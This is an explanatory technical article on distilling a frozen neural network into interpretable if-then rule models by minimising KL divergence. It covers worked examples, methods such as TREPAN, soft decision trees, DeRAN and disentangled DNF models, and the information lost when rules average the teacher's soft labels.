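# Distilling a frozen neural network into an interpretable rule model with KL divergence: fidelity, capacity and the cost of simplicity

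## The frozen network, the rule model and the loss between them

Distilling a neural network into rules means fitting a small set of readable if-then statements to the network's outputs. The network is the teacher, and its weights stay frozen during the fitting. The rule model is the student. A training algorithm adjusts it until its output probabilities are close to the teacher's, usually as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The resulting rules may match the network well but still predict the truth badly. Even rules that match the network and predict accurately may work very differently from it internally.

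### The teacher and its soft labels

For distillation, the teacher is a fixed function that takes an input, such as a loan applicant's record, and returns a probability for each class (here "defaults" and "repays"). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argues for viewing what a network has learned as this mapping from inputs to outputs, which isn't tied to one form of model. People tend to identify the knowledge with the network's weights, which makes it hard to see how it could move into a model of another form.

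The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes them sum to 1. Logits of 2.2 and 0 become about 0.9 and 0.1. So do logits of 5.2 and 3, since only the differences matter. (Many distillation methods first divide the logits by a temperature, which flattens the result.)

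The network's full distribution over classes for an input is called a soft label, while a hard label keeps only the most probable class. Two applicants with default probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore have the same hard label. Hard labels discard more information when there are many classes. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network shown a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". Those ratios reflect how the network generalises.

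The student learns to match the teacher on a set of inputs called the transfer set. The teacher supplies the targets, so these inputs do not need true labels. They can be the original training data or unlabelled records.

### Rules, rule lists and rule sets

A predicate is a true-or-false test on an input, such as "missed a payment in the past year". A literal is a predicate or its negation. A rule joins literals with AND and gives an output when all of them hold. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, write the output as a probability distribution over the classes, which is the form distillation needs. An example of such a rule is "IF missed a payment AND income under 30,000 THEN default 0.9, repay 0.1".

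One rule covers only part of the input space, so a model needs several, which can be combined in two main ways. One is a rule list, which is ordered. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the output, and a default at the end covers inputs that match no rule. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) gives one for predicting income, which begins: if capital gains are at least 5,119, high; else if single, low; else if employed in the private sector with a bachelor's degree, high. A single person with a bachelor's degree, a private-sector job and no capital gains is predicted "low", because the rule about single people comes first. The third rule therefore applies only to people who aren't single and whose capital gains are below 5,119. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as a drawback of lists in general, because a reader has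 to understand all the earlier rules to interpret the one that fired.

The rules in a rule set have no order. In the simplest version, which *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* (2019) uses for two classes, the output is positive if at least one rule holds and negative otherwise. If rules carry probabilities or support different classes, the model also needs a way to handle inputs for which several rules hold. Many methods rank the rules and apply the highest-ranked one that holds, but Yang and van Leeuwen object that this implicitly reintroduces an order. In their example, a model classifies a patient with a fever as having flu. If a higher-ranked rule links blood in the stool to dysentery, then the absence of blood is part of the reason for the flu classification, though the flu rule does not mention it. Yang and van Leeuwen instead pool the training cases covered by the overlapping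 rules and use the pool's class frequencies, unless one rule's cases all lie within the other's, in which case they use the narrower rule.

Student models trained by gradient descent usually sum the contributions of their rules. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled a neural controller for 5G mobile networks into rules that each add a weighted score to one action. Softmax then turns the actions' total scores into probabilities.

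### KL divergence and the training objective

Write $p$ for the teacher's distribution on one input and $q$ for the student's. The KL divergence from teacher to student is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the frozen network's distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the network's probability to the rule model's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

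If a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and a student assigns 0.7 and 0.3, the forward KL, which distillation normally uses, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116 nats. The reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over the student's distribution, giving 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154 nats. The two directions differ, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the choice of direction affects which errors a student makes.

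Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$. This equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, in this case 0.441 = 0.116 + 0.325. Because the teacher is frozen, its entropy is constant, so minimising the cross-entropy gives the same student as minimising the forward KL.

Matching is half of the objective. The other half is a charge for size, without which the best student would simply be the largest. For a transfer set of $N$ inputs:

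$$\min_q \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_n)\,\|\,q(x_n)\big) \; + \; \lambda\, C(q)$$

The first term measures how closely the student follows the teacher on the transfer set. $C$ measures complexity, for instance as the number of literals or rules, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much each added unit of complexity must reduce the mismatch to be worth including. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the same two-part formula for interpretable surrogates in general, where complexity can also be measured by tree depth or sparsity. *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* uses agreement instead of KL and a penalty of 0.01 per rule, so an extra rule has to raise agreement with the network by at least one percentage point.

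A toy case shows the price at work. Suppose the transfer set holds four applicants, and the teacher's default probabilities are 0.9 (missed payment and low income), 0.7 (missed payment only), 0.3 (low income only) and 0.1 (neither). Here are three candidate rule lists, with complexity counted in literals:

| Rule list (probability of default) | Literals | Average KL | Total at λ = 0.005 | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.02 |
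|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed → 0.8; otherwise 0.2 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.042 | **0.052** |
| missed → 0.8; else low income → 0.3; otherwise 0.1 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.026 | **0.036** | 0.056 |
| missed AND low income → 0.9; else missed → 0.7; else low income → 0.3; otherwise 0.1 | 4 | 0 | **0.020** | 0.040 | 0.080 |

Each value of the complexity penalty selects a different rule list. All three lists predict the teacher's top class for every applicant, so comparing hard labels could not distinguish them.

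Some methods add a term for the true labels. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, weight the KL term by α and the ordinary classification loss by 1 − α. Hinton and colleagues had earlier found such a mixture helpful, because a small student cannot match the soft labels exactly and does better to err towards the correct answer. The mixture makes sense when the aim is accuracy, but it means the student is no longer trained only to copy the teacher.

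### From queries to gradients

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik described TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained network. It uses the network as an oracle that can classify any input the algorithm constructs. A decision tree is closely related to a rule set, because each path from root to leaf is a conjunction of conditions, and no two paths overlap.

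TREPAN first relabels the training examples with the network's predictions. It then repeatedly expands the node with the largest possible gain in fidelity, estimated as the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. An ordinary tree learner has less data at deeper nodes, since each split divides the examples again. TREPAN generates more by drawing random feature values that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the node and running the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a split. A split may also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".

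Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN trees of at most 15 internal nodes on four problems. The trees gave the same class as the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees that C4.5, a standard learner, grew from the true labels. On heart disease, the network scored 84.5%, the TREPAN tree 81.8% and the C4.5 tree 71.0%. On a task of finding protein-coding regions in DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 internal nodes and the C4.5 tree had 155, although TREPAN's splits were more complicated. These results suggest that training a small tree to imitate a good network can work better than training it directly on the data.

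TREPAN used hard labels. Soft labels became the standard target through work on model compression, in which Rich Caruana and collaborators trained one small model to reproduce a large ensemble. Hinton and colleagues generalised the method and showed how much information soft labels can carry. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained without regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) fitted plain decision trees to a network's logits, which made them about 1% to 5% more accurate than ordinary trees of the same depth.

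Rule students trained by gradient descent combined the two lines of work. Soft decision trees were an early form, and *RuDi* (2022) fitted a network of logical layers to a teacher's outputs and extracted rules from it. Suh and Jha's student is a network of logic gates in which gradient descent selects both the gates and the wiring. They froze a conventional network as teacher and tried four variants of distillation on 20 tabular datasets. Results varied widely. The best variant raised balanced accuracy from 59.4% to 74.9% on a liver-disease dataset, but no variant helped on a stroke dataset. On two datasets, the best student scored higher than both its undistilled counterpart and its teacher (86.6% against the teacher's 83.8% on heart disease). To score higher, these students must have disagreed with their teachers on some cases, so they were not exact copies.

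### Neighbouring tasks

*Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) works in the opposite direction, putting rules written by people into a network. One rule for judging sentiment is that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the sentiment of B. At each training step, the method shifts the student network's current output distribution towards predictions that satisfy the rules, with a KL term to keep the shift small. The shifted distribution is the teacher for that step. The method also uses KL divergence, a teacher and a student, but its teacher changes throughout training and its end product is a network.

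Yang and van Leeuwen's method learns rules from labelled data, which requires no teacher. Switching to distillation can take only a small change in code. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, the user can make a decision tree stand in for a network by training it on the network's predicted labels instead of the original ones. This small change matters because the network's mistakes then count as correct answers during training.

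Other methods explain one prediction at a time. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how LIME perturbs a single input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model around that input. The weights that explain one applicant's result fairly well may be useless for the next applicant. A distilled rule model has to match the network across the whole transfer set, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* points out that a global approximation of the network may smooth over regions where the network behaves differently.

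### What people want the rules for

Some people distil a network to audit it. The network stays in use, and the rules help a reader check whether it depends on a forbidden attribute or has a threshold in the wrong place. In the terms of *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), the rules are then a post hoc explanation, which can mislead. An auditor needs evidence that the rules closely match the network on the inputs that matter for the audit, including rare ones that hardly affect an average. Accuracy on the true labels cannot replace this evidence, because a rule model that corrects the network's errors also hides them.

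Others want to replace the network. Lu and colleagues built their rules to run a live 5G testbed, because operators could check them line by line and the same conditions would always produce the same action. Their teacher keeps learning, and only its logged outputs serve as fixed targets. The test of a replacement is how well it does the job. The symbolic controllers earned 78% of the teacher's reward when dividing capacity between services and 87% when moving phones between cells. Fidelity to the network is a poor proxy for this performance. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear stand-in for a network that predicts medical insurance costs matched the network closely, with a score of 0.92, but still did worse on the actual costs.

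Rule models can also aid discovery. Craven and Shavlik hoped that readable trees would reveal features of the data whose importance nobody had recognised. Such a finding is a claim about the world and needs testing on fresh data, because the network may have learned a chance pattern in its training set. A claim about how the network computes is harder to support because, as Vidal and Ferry note, models with nearly identical performance can rely on different features. Researchers dispute whether rules that match a network's outputs explain it at all. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a candidate rule to reproduce the model's soft outputs, accuracy and individual decisions, and to keep matching the model after the experimenters disable the parts of the network that the rule leaves out.

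## How rules are trained to match a network's probabilities

Gradient descent cannot adjust a crisp rule. If a rule tests whether income is under 30,000, moving the threshold to 30,001 usually changes no prediction on the transfer set, so the KL loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points. Most rule students therefore start with soft predicates, which take values between 0 and 1 that change smoothly as the thresholds move. A later step turns the soft rules into ordinary if-then statements.

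DeRAN, the system that Lu and colleagues built for 5G networks, goes through all of these steps. Its rules handle handover. A phone is in the overlap of two cells, and every half second the controller decides whether the phone stays with the serving cell or switches to the target cell. (DeRAN's other task, dividing capacity between services, has continuous outputs, so there it fits formulas instead of rules.)

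### Soft predicates

The teacher takes in raw measurements such as signal power, delay and error rates. DeRAN's rules instead use five concepts that experts named in advance: the signal quality and load of each cell, and the degradation of service. A small neural network computes each concept, as a number between 0 and 1, from the measurements that the experts assigned to it. To train these networks, Lu and colleagues attached a temporary linear layer that reconstructed the teacher's outputs from the concept values, and minimised the squared error. They then discarded the layer and froze the networks. If the five numbers leave out something that the teacher uses, the rules cannot recover it.

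A predicate compares a concept with a threshold, or one concept with another. Its soft value is

$$v_p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_p \cdot \mathbf{c} + b_p), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ holds the concept values. The weights $\mathbf{w}_p$ are zero for every concept that the predicate does not mention, and training sets the remaining weights and the offset $b_p$. Take the predicate "the target cell's load is low" with a weight of −20 and an offset of 9.4 (made-up values). At a load of 0.47 the sum is zero and the predicate's value is 0.5, so 0.47 is the threshold. A load of 0.40 gives 0.80 and a load of 0.54 gives 0.20. Larger weights make the change steeper, and changing the offset moves the threshold.

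Lu and colleagues describe these values as confidence that the predicate holds. "Degree of truth" may be a safer reading, since nothing in the training ensures that a predicate with a value of 0.8 holds 80% of the time.

### From predicates to class scores

A rule's activation is the product of its predicates' values. In the example from Lu and colleagues, a handover rule combines "target signal is strong", at 0.9, with "target load is low", at 0.2. Its activation is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it supports switching only weakly.

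The product of the predicates' values matches logical AND when every value is 0 or 1. For values in between, it penalizes long rules. Two predicates at 0.9 give 0.81, but ten give only 0.35, even though each one nearly holds.

Each rule proposes one action. DeRAN gives every rule a trainable weight $w_u$ and normalises these weights among the rules for the same action. The score of action $n$, whose rules form the set $R_n$, is then a weighted average of their activations:

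$$s_n = \sum_{u \in R_n} \alpha_u v_u, \qquad \alpha_u = \frac{e^{w_u}}{\sum_{u' \in R_n} e^{w_{u'}}}$$

The rule layer builds on NUDGE, a method for game-playing agents introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023). NUDGE uses a trained network to search for candidate rules, starting from very general ones and adding one condition at a time. A candidate scores well if, used alone, it gives action probabilities similar to the network's. The score also corrects for how often the rule's conditions hold. In a game about keys and chests, this search produced a policy with 8 rules, while a version without the network's guidance had 40 rules and performed worse.

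NUDGE then tunes the rule weights on the game's reward, so it uses the network only to choose the candidate rules. DeRAN replaces this reward-based tuning with distillation.

### One training step

DeRAN's training data are logs of the states that the teacher met and the outputs that it produced. Lu and colleagues divide both the teacher's outputs and the student's scores by a temperature κ, apply softmax to each, and minimise the average forward KL divergence. For a softmax student, the slope of this loss with respect to a score is simple:

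$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_n} = \frac{q_n - p_n}{\kappa}$$

As before, $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. Training raises the student's score for an action when $q$ gives it less probability than $p$ does, and lowers the score when $q$ gives it more.

Suppose the handover rule above is the only rule for switching, so switching scores 0.18, and staying scores 0.68. At temperature 1, the student gives staying a probability of 0.62. If the teacher gives it 0.90, the KL divergence is 0.199 nats, and its slope is −0.28 with respect to the staying score and +0.28 with respect to the switching score. Gradient descent therefore raises the staying score and lowers the switching score.

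The correction then passes back into the switching rule. Each predicate's slope is 0.28 times the other predicate's value, which gives 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.25 for the load predicate and 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the signal predicate. The sigmoid multiplies each slope by $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the predicate's own value. This factor is 0.16 for the load predicate and 0.09 for the signal predicate, so one step of plain gradient descent moves the load predicate's offset eight times as far as the signal predicate's.

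A predicate near zero therefore nearly stops the other predicates in its rule from learning, and in a long rule several may be near zero at once. *RuDi* avoids most of this problem by having each logical unit combine only two inputs.

### A ceiling on confidence

DeRAN's output formula limits which teachers it can match. Activations lie between 0 and 1, and each score is a weighted average of activations, so scores also lie between 0 and 1. Two actions can differ by at most 1. At temperature 1, the student's top probability is therefore at most

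$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} = 0.73$$

A teacher whose two outputs differ by 3 assigns a probability of 0.95 to the action with the higher output. The closest possible student is still 0.170 nats away from this teacher, however many rules it has. The highest probability a student can assign to any action falls as the number of actions grows, and with five actions it cannot exceed 0.40.

Changing the temperature does not remove the limit, because κ divides the teacher's scores as well as the student's. At κ = 0.25 the student can reach a probability of 0.98, but the teacher's gap of 3 becomes 12. With two actions, the student can match the teacher's gap exactly only if that gap is at most 1 before the division by κ. A trainable multiplier on the student's scores would remove this restriction.

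How often the limit matters depends on the scale of the teacher's outputs. DeRAN's handover teacher is a Double DQN, a network that estimates the long-run reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its action probabilities come only from applying softmax to these estimates. Doubling every reward would double the gaps between the estimates and so raise the top action's probability, without changing which action the teacher chooses.

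The ceiling does little harm when the controller is running, because the controller needs only the top action, but it would matter to an auditor who wanted to know the teacher's confidence. The ceiling may also make the soft rules easier to turn into crisp ones, because the loss keeps pushing activations towards 0 and 1 when the teacher's gap is above 1.

### Compilation into a table

After training, DeRAN keeps the rule with the largest normalised weight for each action and discards rules whose weight falls below a threshold. Lu and colleagues describe the result as "one deterministic branch per candidate action". A penalty on size could do some of this pruning during training.

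The table that they print for handover has four:

1. If the target's signal quality exceeds the serving cell's by more than 0.12 and the target's load is below 0.47, switch.
2. Otherwise, if the serving cell's signal quality is below 0.32 and the target's is above 0.58, switch.
3. Otherwise, if service degradation is above 0.50, the target's signal quality is above 0.63 and its load is below 0.42, switch.
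4. Otherwise, stay.

Three branches lead to switching, which is more consistent with the pruning threshold than with the description. The scoring formula gives each action its own rules, but no rule for staying remains with its own conditions, so staying has become the default.

The table also combines its rules differently from the soft model that Lu and colleagues trained, in which a rule's influence depends on its normalised weight. Suppose the three switching rules have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only the third holds, and staying scores 0.4. In the soft model, switching scores about 0.2, which is lower than staying, but in the table the third rule alone is enough to switch. NUDGE's scoring is closer to the table's logic because it takes a smooth maximum over an action's rules, so one strong rule can give the action a high score.

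The table may still be a good controller despite these differences, but it needs to be tested separately, because a low KL divergence for the soft model is weak evidence of how good the table is.

### What DeRAN achieved

Lu and colleagues tested the compiled controller on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones, in five runs of 10,000 decisions each. They compared it with two other methods fitted to the same logs. Metis fits a decision tree to the raw measurements, and SymbXRL builds a graph that links logical descriptions of the network's state to actions. DeRAN's mean reward per step was 0.71, against 0.55 for SymbXRL and 0.38 for Metis.

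DeRAN was also much smaller. Lu and colleagues measured size in atoms, the smallest units of each representation, and counted 26 for DeRAN, 152 for SymbXRL and 103 for Metis. (A second table in the paper gives DeRAN 25.) DeRAN's printed rules contain only seven predicates, but their variables, constants, comparison signs and ANDs add up to 26. In a decision tree, each node counts as one atom even if it contains a whole comparison, so the count, if anything, understates Metis's size. But it leaves out the neural networks that compute DeRAN's concepts, which a reader would need to understand to know exactly what "signal quality above 0.58" means.

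Lu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system:

| Version | Share of teacher's reward | 99th-percentile delay (ms) | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.000 | 172 | – |
| Full DeRAN | 0.871 | 135 | 26 |
| Raw measurements instead of concepts | 0.543 | 388 | 44 |
| Concepts free to use any measurement | 0.782 | 342 | 38 |
| Linear layer instead of rules | 0.794 | 172 | 30 |
| Dense network instead of rules | 0.868 | 148 | 2,105 |
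| No replay of safe decisions | 0.805 | 265 | 26 |

The dense network used the same five concepts as the rules and had far more freedom, but it earned no more reward. The if-then form therefore seems to have reduced reward very little on this task, and most of the shortfall against the teacher probably comes from the concepts or from training on a fixed log. On the capacity-sharing task, the readable form lowered reward more noticeably. The formulas earned 78% of the teacher's reward, while a dense network earned 86.8%.

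Concepts made the largest difference, since what the rules can express depends heavily on the vocabulary someone supplies. Without concepts, DeRAN's rules fell to 54% of the teacher's reward. If a mean reward of 0.71 corresponds to 87%, SymbXRL's 0.55 is about 67%, so DeRAN's rules, working from raw measurements, would have earned less than this rival.

The last row concerns a separate action filter. Before the controller acts, a small neural network estimates the risk that the proposed action will lead to poor service. If the risk is too high, the system finds the most similar past situation in which an action turned out to be safe and repeats that action. The filter raised the reward from 80.5% to 87.1% of the teacher's and roughly halved the worst delays. The 80.5% figure is the better estimate of what the rules achieve by themselves. An operator who audits the rules should know that the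 filter sometimes overrides them.

These figures measure how well the controller does its job. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the table and the teacher chose the same action. A student could earn 87% of the reward by copying most of the teacher's decisions, or by making many different ones that work nearly as well. DeRAN's delays were shorter than its teacher's, so some of its decisions must have differed. Shorter delays are good for phone users, but the differing decisions make the table a less accurate description of the teacher.

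### Soft decision trees

Gradient-trained students of this general kind go back at least to Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. An ordinary decision tree sends an input left or right at each node. A soft tree sends it both ways, with a probability for each. The probability of going right at node $i$ is

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big)$$

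where β controls how sharp the decision is. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end, much as DeRAN multiplies predicate values. Each leaf holds one fixed distribution over the classes.

The tree's size stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the nodes and leaves together. Frosst and Hinton found that training could get stuck, with some nodes sending nearly every input to the same side. They added a penalty that pushes each node towards an even split, and weakened the penalty further down the tree, where an uneven split is more often correct.

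Their loss compares each leaf's distribution with the target separately and weights the results by the path probabilities:

$$\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x}) \Big(-\sum_k T_k \ln Q^{\ell}_k\Big)$$

$P^\ell$ is the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, $Q^\ell$ is that leaf's distribution and $T$ is the target. (The formula in the paper also takes the logarithm of the whole sum, which would be undefined because the sum is never positive, so this version follows the verbal description.) Comparing leaves separately is stricter than comparing the tree's average output. Suppose the target is 50/50 and an input is equally likely to reach a leaf at 90/10 or one at 10/90. The average matches the target exactly, so its KL divergence is zero, but the leaf-by-leaf loss is 0.51 nats above its minimum. The loss therefore favours trees that send each input to a single suitable leaf.

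On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% test accuracy when trained on the true labels. A tree trained on a mix of the true labels and the predictions of a neural network, the teacher, reached 96.76%. This closed about half of the gap to the teacher's own 99.21%. Using a teacher also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% at predicting the winner of Connect Four games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% at recognising letters, where the teacher was a group of networks with 95.9% accuracy. Frosst and Hinton report only accuracy, which doesn't measure how closely the trees copied their teachers.

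These trees are harder to read than ordinary decision trees because every leaf contributes to the averaged output. Fully explaining one prediction from a depth-8 tree therefore involves all 255 inner nodes. Frosst and Hinton instead used only the most probable leaf, which reduced the explanation to eight decisions but lowered accuracy slightly. Each decision is still a weighted sum of every pixel. With images, a reader can view the weights as a picture and see, for example, that one node checks for the strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. This doesn't work for data such as income, age and payment history.

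### What crisp rules lose

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a common way to make a soft tree readable. The method first makes each sigmoid infinitely steep, so that every input goes fully left or fully right. It then keeps only the feature with the largest weight at each node, rescales the threshold to match, and keeps only the top action at each leaf. The paper cites earlier work in which this conversion did not reduce performance.

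The second step can do a lot of damage. Suppose a node tests whether 3a + 2.5b is above zero. If a is −1 and b is 2, the sum is 2 and the test succeeds. Keeping only the larger weight turns the test into "a is above zero", which fails for the same input. The new test ignores b, even though b mattered almost as much as a.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured the damage on standard control tasks. The table gives average rewards, and higher is better:

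| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree made crisp | Network | Depth-8 tree distilled from a network | Crisp tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −72 | −75 | −80 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | 241 | −150 | −57 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −191 | −854 | −323 |

On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the soft tree earned the same reward as the network, but its crisp version earned only a quarter as much. Distilling a network into an ordinary tree worked better than making the soft tree crisp on both CartPole and Acrobot, but it also failed badly on Pendulum. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise finds large losses with both methods, especially on Pendulum and LunarLander.

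The last column suggests that the drop in performance comes more from the conversion than from the crisp form itself. It shows results for SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues that keeps the tree crisp throughout training, so no conversion is needed afterward. SYMPOL rounds each sigmoid to 0 or 1 when computing an output but uses the smooth function's slope when computing gradients, a trick known as a straight-through estimator. The resulting trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning and nearly matched the soft trees on Pendulum, where the converted trees had collapsed.

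SYMPOL learns from reward and has no teacher, but a straight-through estimator could also be used with a KL loss. The drawback is that training is unstable, because a change to a split near the root can send many inputs down different paths. Marton and colleagues had to increase the batch size during training to keep it stable.

*RuDi* turns each numerical input into true-or-false tests before training, with thresholds at fixed percentiles of the data. Each logical unit then selects its two inputs through a softmax whose temperature falls from 1 to 0.0001. Ignoring the random noise the method adds, two options with weights of 2 and 1 have shares of 0.73 and 0.27 at the start. At a temperature of 0.1, the first option's share is above 0.9999. The selections are almost all-or-nothing by the end of training, so the final conversion to definite rules changes little. Logic-gate students such as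 Suh and Jha's must also end up with definite gates and connections. *RuDi*'s rules have at most four literals. However, its loss measures only whether the student ranks cases in the same order as the teacher, so it does not train the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

### Splitting entangled rules

Even when every input is already true or false, rounding a rule's weights can change what it does. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, studied this problem in networks that imitate a simple logical form: an OR of several ANDs. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. A unit in the AND layer computes

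$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|$$

and fires if the result is above zero. A positive weight asks for an input to be true and a negative weight asks for it to be false. If every input is as the weights ask, the result equals the largest weight in absolute terms. Each input that is not subtracts twice its own weight. The unit therefore fires as long as the violated weights add up to less than half of the largest one.

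In an example from the paper, the weights are −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, so the limit is 3. The unit still fires if an input violates one weight of size 2, but not if it violates two of them or either weight of size 6. It therefore fires on four of the 32 possible inputs: one that satisfies all five weights and three that violate a single small one.

The usual conversion, thresholding, drops all weights below some cutoff and treats the rest as equal conditions in one rule. No cutoff works for this unit, because it requires the two conditions with large weights and at least two of the other three. A rule that keeps all five conditions holds for only one of the four correct inputs. A rule that keeps only the two with large weights covers all four but adds four wrong ones. Baugh and colleagues call such a unit entangled.

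The algorithm instead represents the unit with several rules. Every condition whose weight is at least half the largest weight must appear in all of them. The algorithm then looks for the largest groups of conditions with smaller weights that a rule can leave out without exceeding the limit. Here each group contains one condition, which gives three rules of four literals each. Together, the rules reproduce the unit's behaviour exactly, but they use twelve literals, compared with five from thresholding.

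Baugh and colleagues compared the two conversions on ten datasets using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Thresholding lowered the score by between 0.031 and 0.316, and splitting lowered it by between 0.003 and 0.043. The difference was largest on mushroom classification, where thresholding lowered the score by 0.316 and splitting lowered it by 0.029. The corresponding drops were 0.159 and 0.007 on data about the cell cycle of budding yeast, and 0.122 and 0.027 on car evaluations.

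Splitting did slightly worse on one dataset, Covertype, which covers forest types (a loss of 0.043 against 0.036). On this dataset, the network also had to learn its own predicates from numerical inputs. These predicates can take values between −1 and 1, so splitting is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

The rule sets stayed fairly small. The mushroom models averaged fewer than four rules of about three literals each. On a diabetes dataset, the models had about 28 rules, while an ordinary decision tree had more than 31,000 branches. But the running time of splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so it is practical only if training leaves most weights at zero.

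The OR layer remains a weak point. Its inputs are the outputs of the AND units, which often lie between −1 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, an OR unit with weights of 3.43 and 1.28 receives inputs of −0.52 and 0.54. Its output is slightly positive, so it counts as true. Rounding the inputs to −1 and 1 makes the output clearly negative, although neither input has changed sign. Baugh and colleagues tried splitting the OR units too, but simple thresholding worked better.

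These models were trained on true labels, so their F1 losses measure accuracy, not how far a distilled student would move from its teacher. Measuring that would require comparing the teacher's outputs with those of the final crisp rules on the same inputs, after all weights have been rounded.

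## What the KL divergence keeps and what it averages away

A crisp rule gives the same output distribution to every input it covers, but the network may give each of those inputs a different soft label. With forward KL, there are exact formulas for the single distribution that best fits those labels and for the loss that remains.

### The information that rules discard

A rule model sorts inputs into cells. In a rule list, each input goes into the cell of the first rule it satisfies, so five rules and a default make six cells.

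Let $X$ be a random input from the transfer set and $R$ the cell that contains it. Let $Y$ be a class drawn with the probabilities in the teacher's soft label for $X$, without using the true label.

Within one cell, let $w_x$ be the share of cases with input $x$, $p_x$ the teacher's soft label for $x$, and $\bar p$ the average of these soft labels. If the rule model gives the whole cell the distribution $q$, its average loss there is

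$$\sum_x w_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q) = \sum_x w_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,\bar p) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

This follows from writing $\ln(p_x/q)$ as $\ln(p_x/\bar p) + \ln(\bar p/q)$ and averaging the two parts separately. The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = \bar p$. The best output for a cell is therefore the average of the teacher's soft labels, and any other output adds the KL divergence from that average. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) state this as a lemma in *The information bottleneck method*. Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005) prove it in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* for all Bregman divergences, a family that includes both KL divergence and squared error.

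The loss that remains is a mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. $I(X;Y)$ is the average KL divergence from each input's soft label to the average soft label of the whole transfer set. It would be zero if the teacher gave every input the same output. $I(X;Y|R)$ is the same quantity measured inside each cell and then averaged over the cells. Because each input belongs to exactly one cell, $I(X;Y)$ splits into what the cell reveals and what only the exact input reveals:

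$$I(X;Y) = I(R;Y) + I(X;Y|R)$$

The lowest average KL that a given set of cells can reach is therefore

$$I(X;Y|R) = I(X;Y) - I(R;Y)$$

This is the information about the teacher's output that the rules discard. *Proceedings of Workshop AEW10* (2017) gives the same identity for any coarser description of a data point. Because the teacher is frozen, $I(X;Y)$ is fixed, so minimising the forward KL means finding the cells that carry the most information about the teacher's output. Many decision-tree learners choose splits by the same quantity, called "information gain", but usually compute it from true labels.

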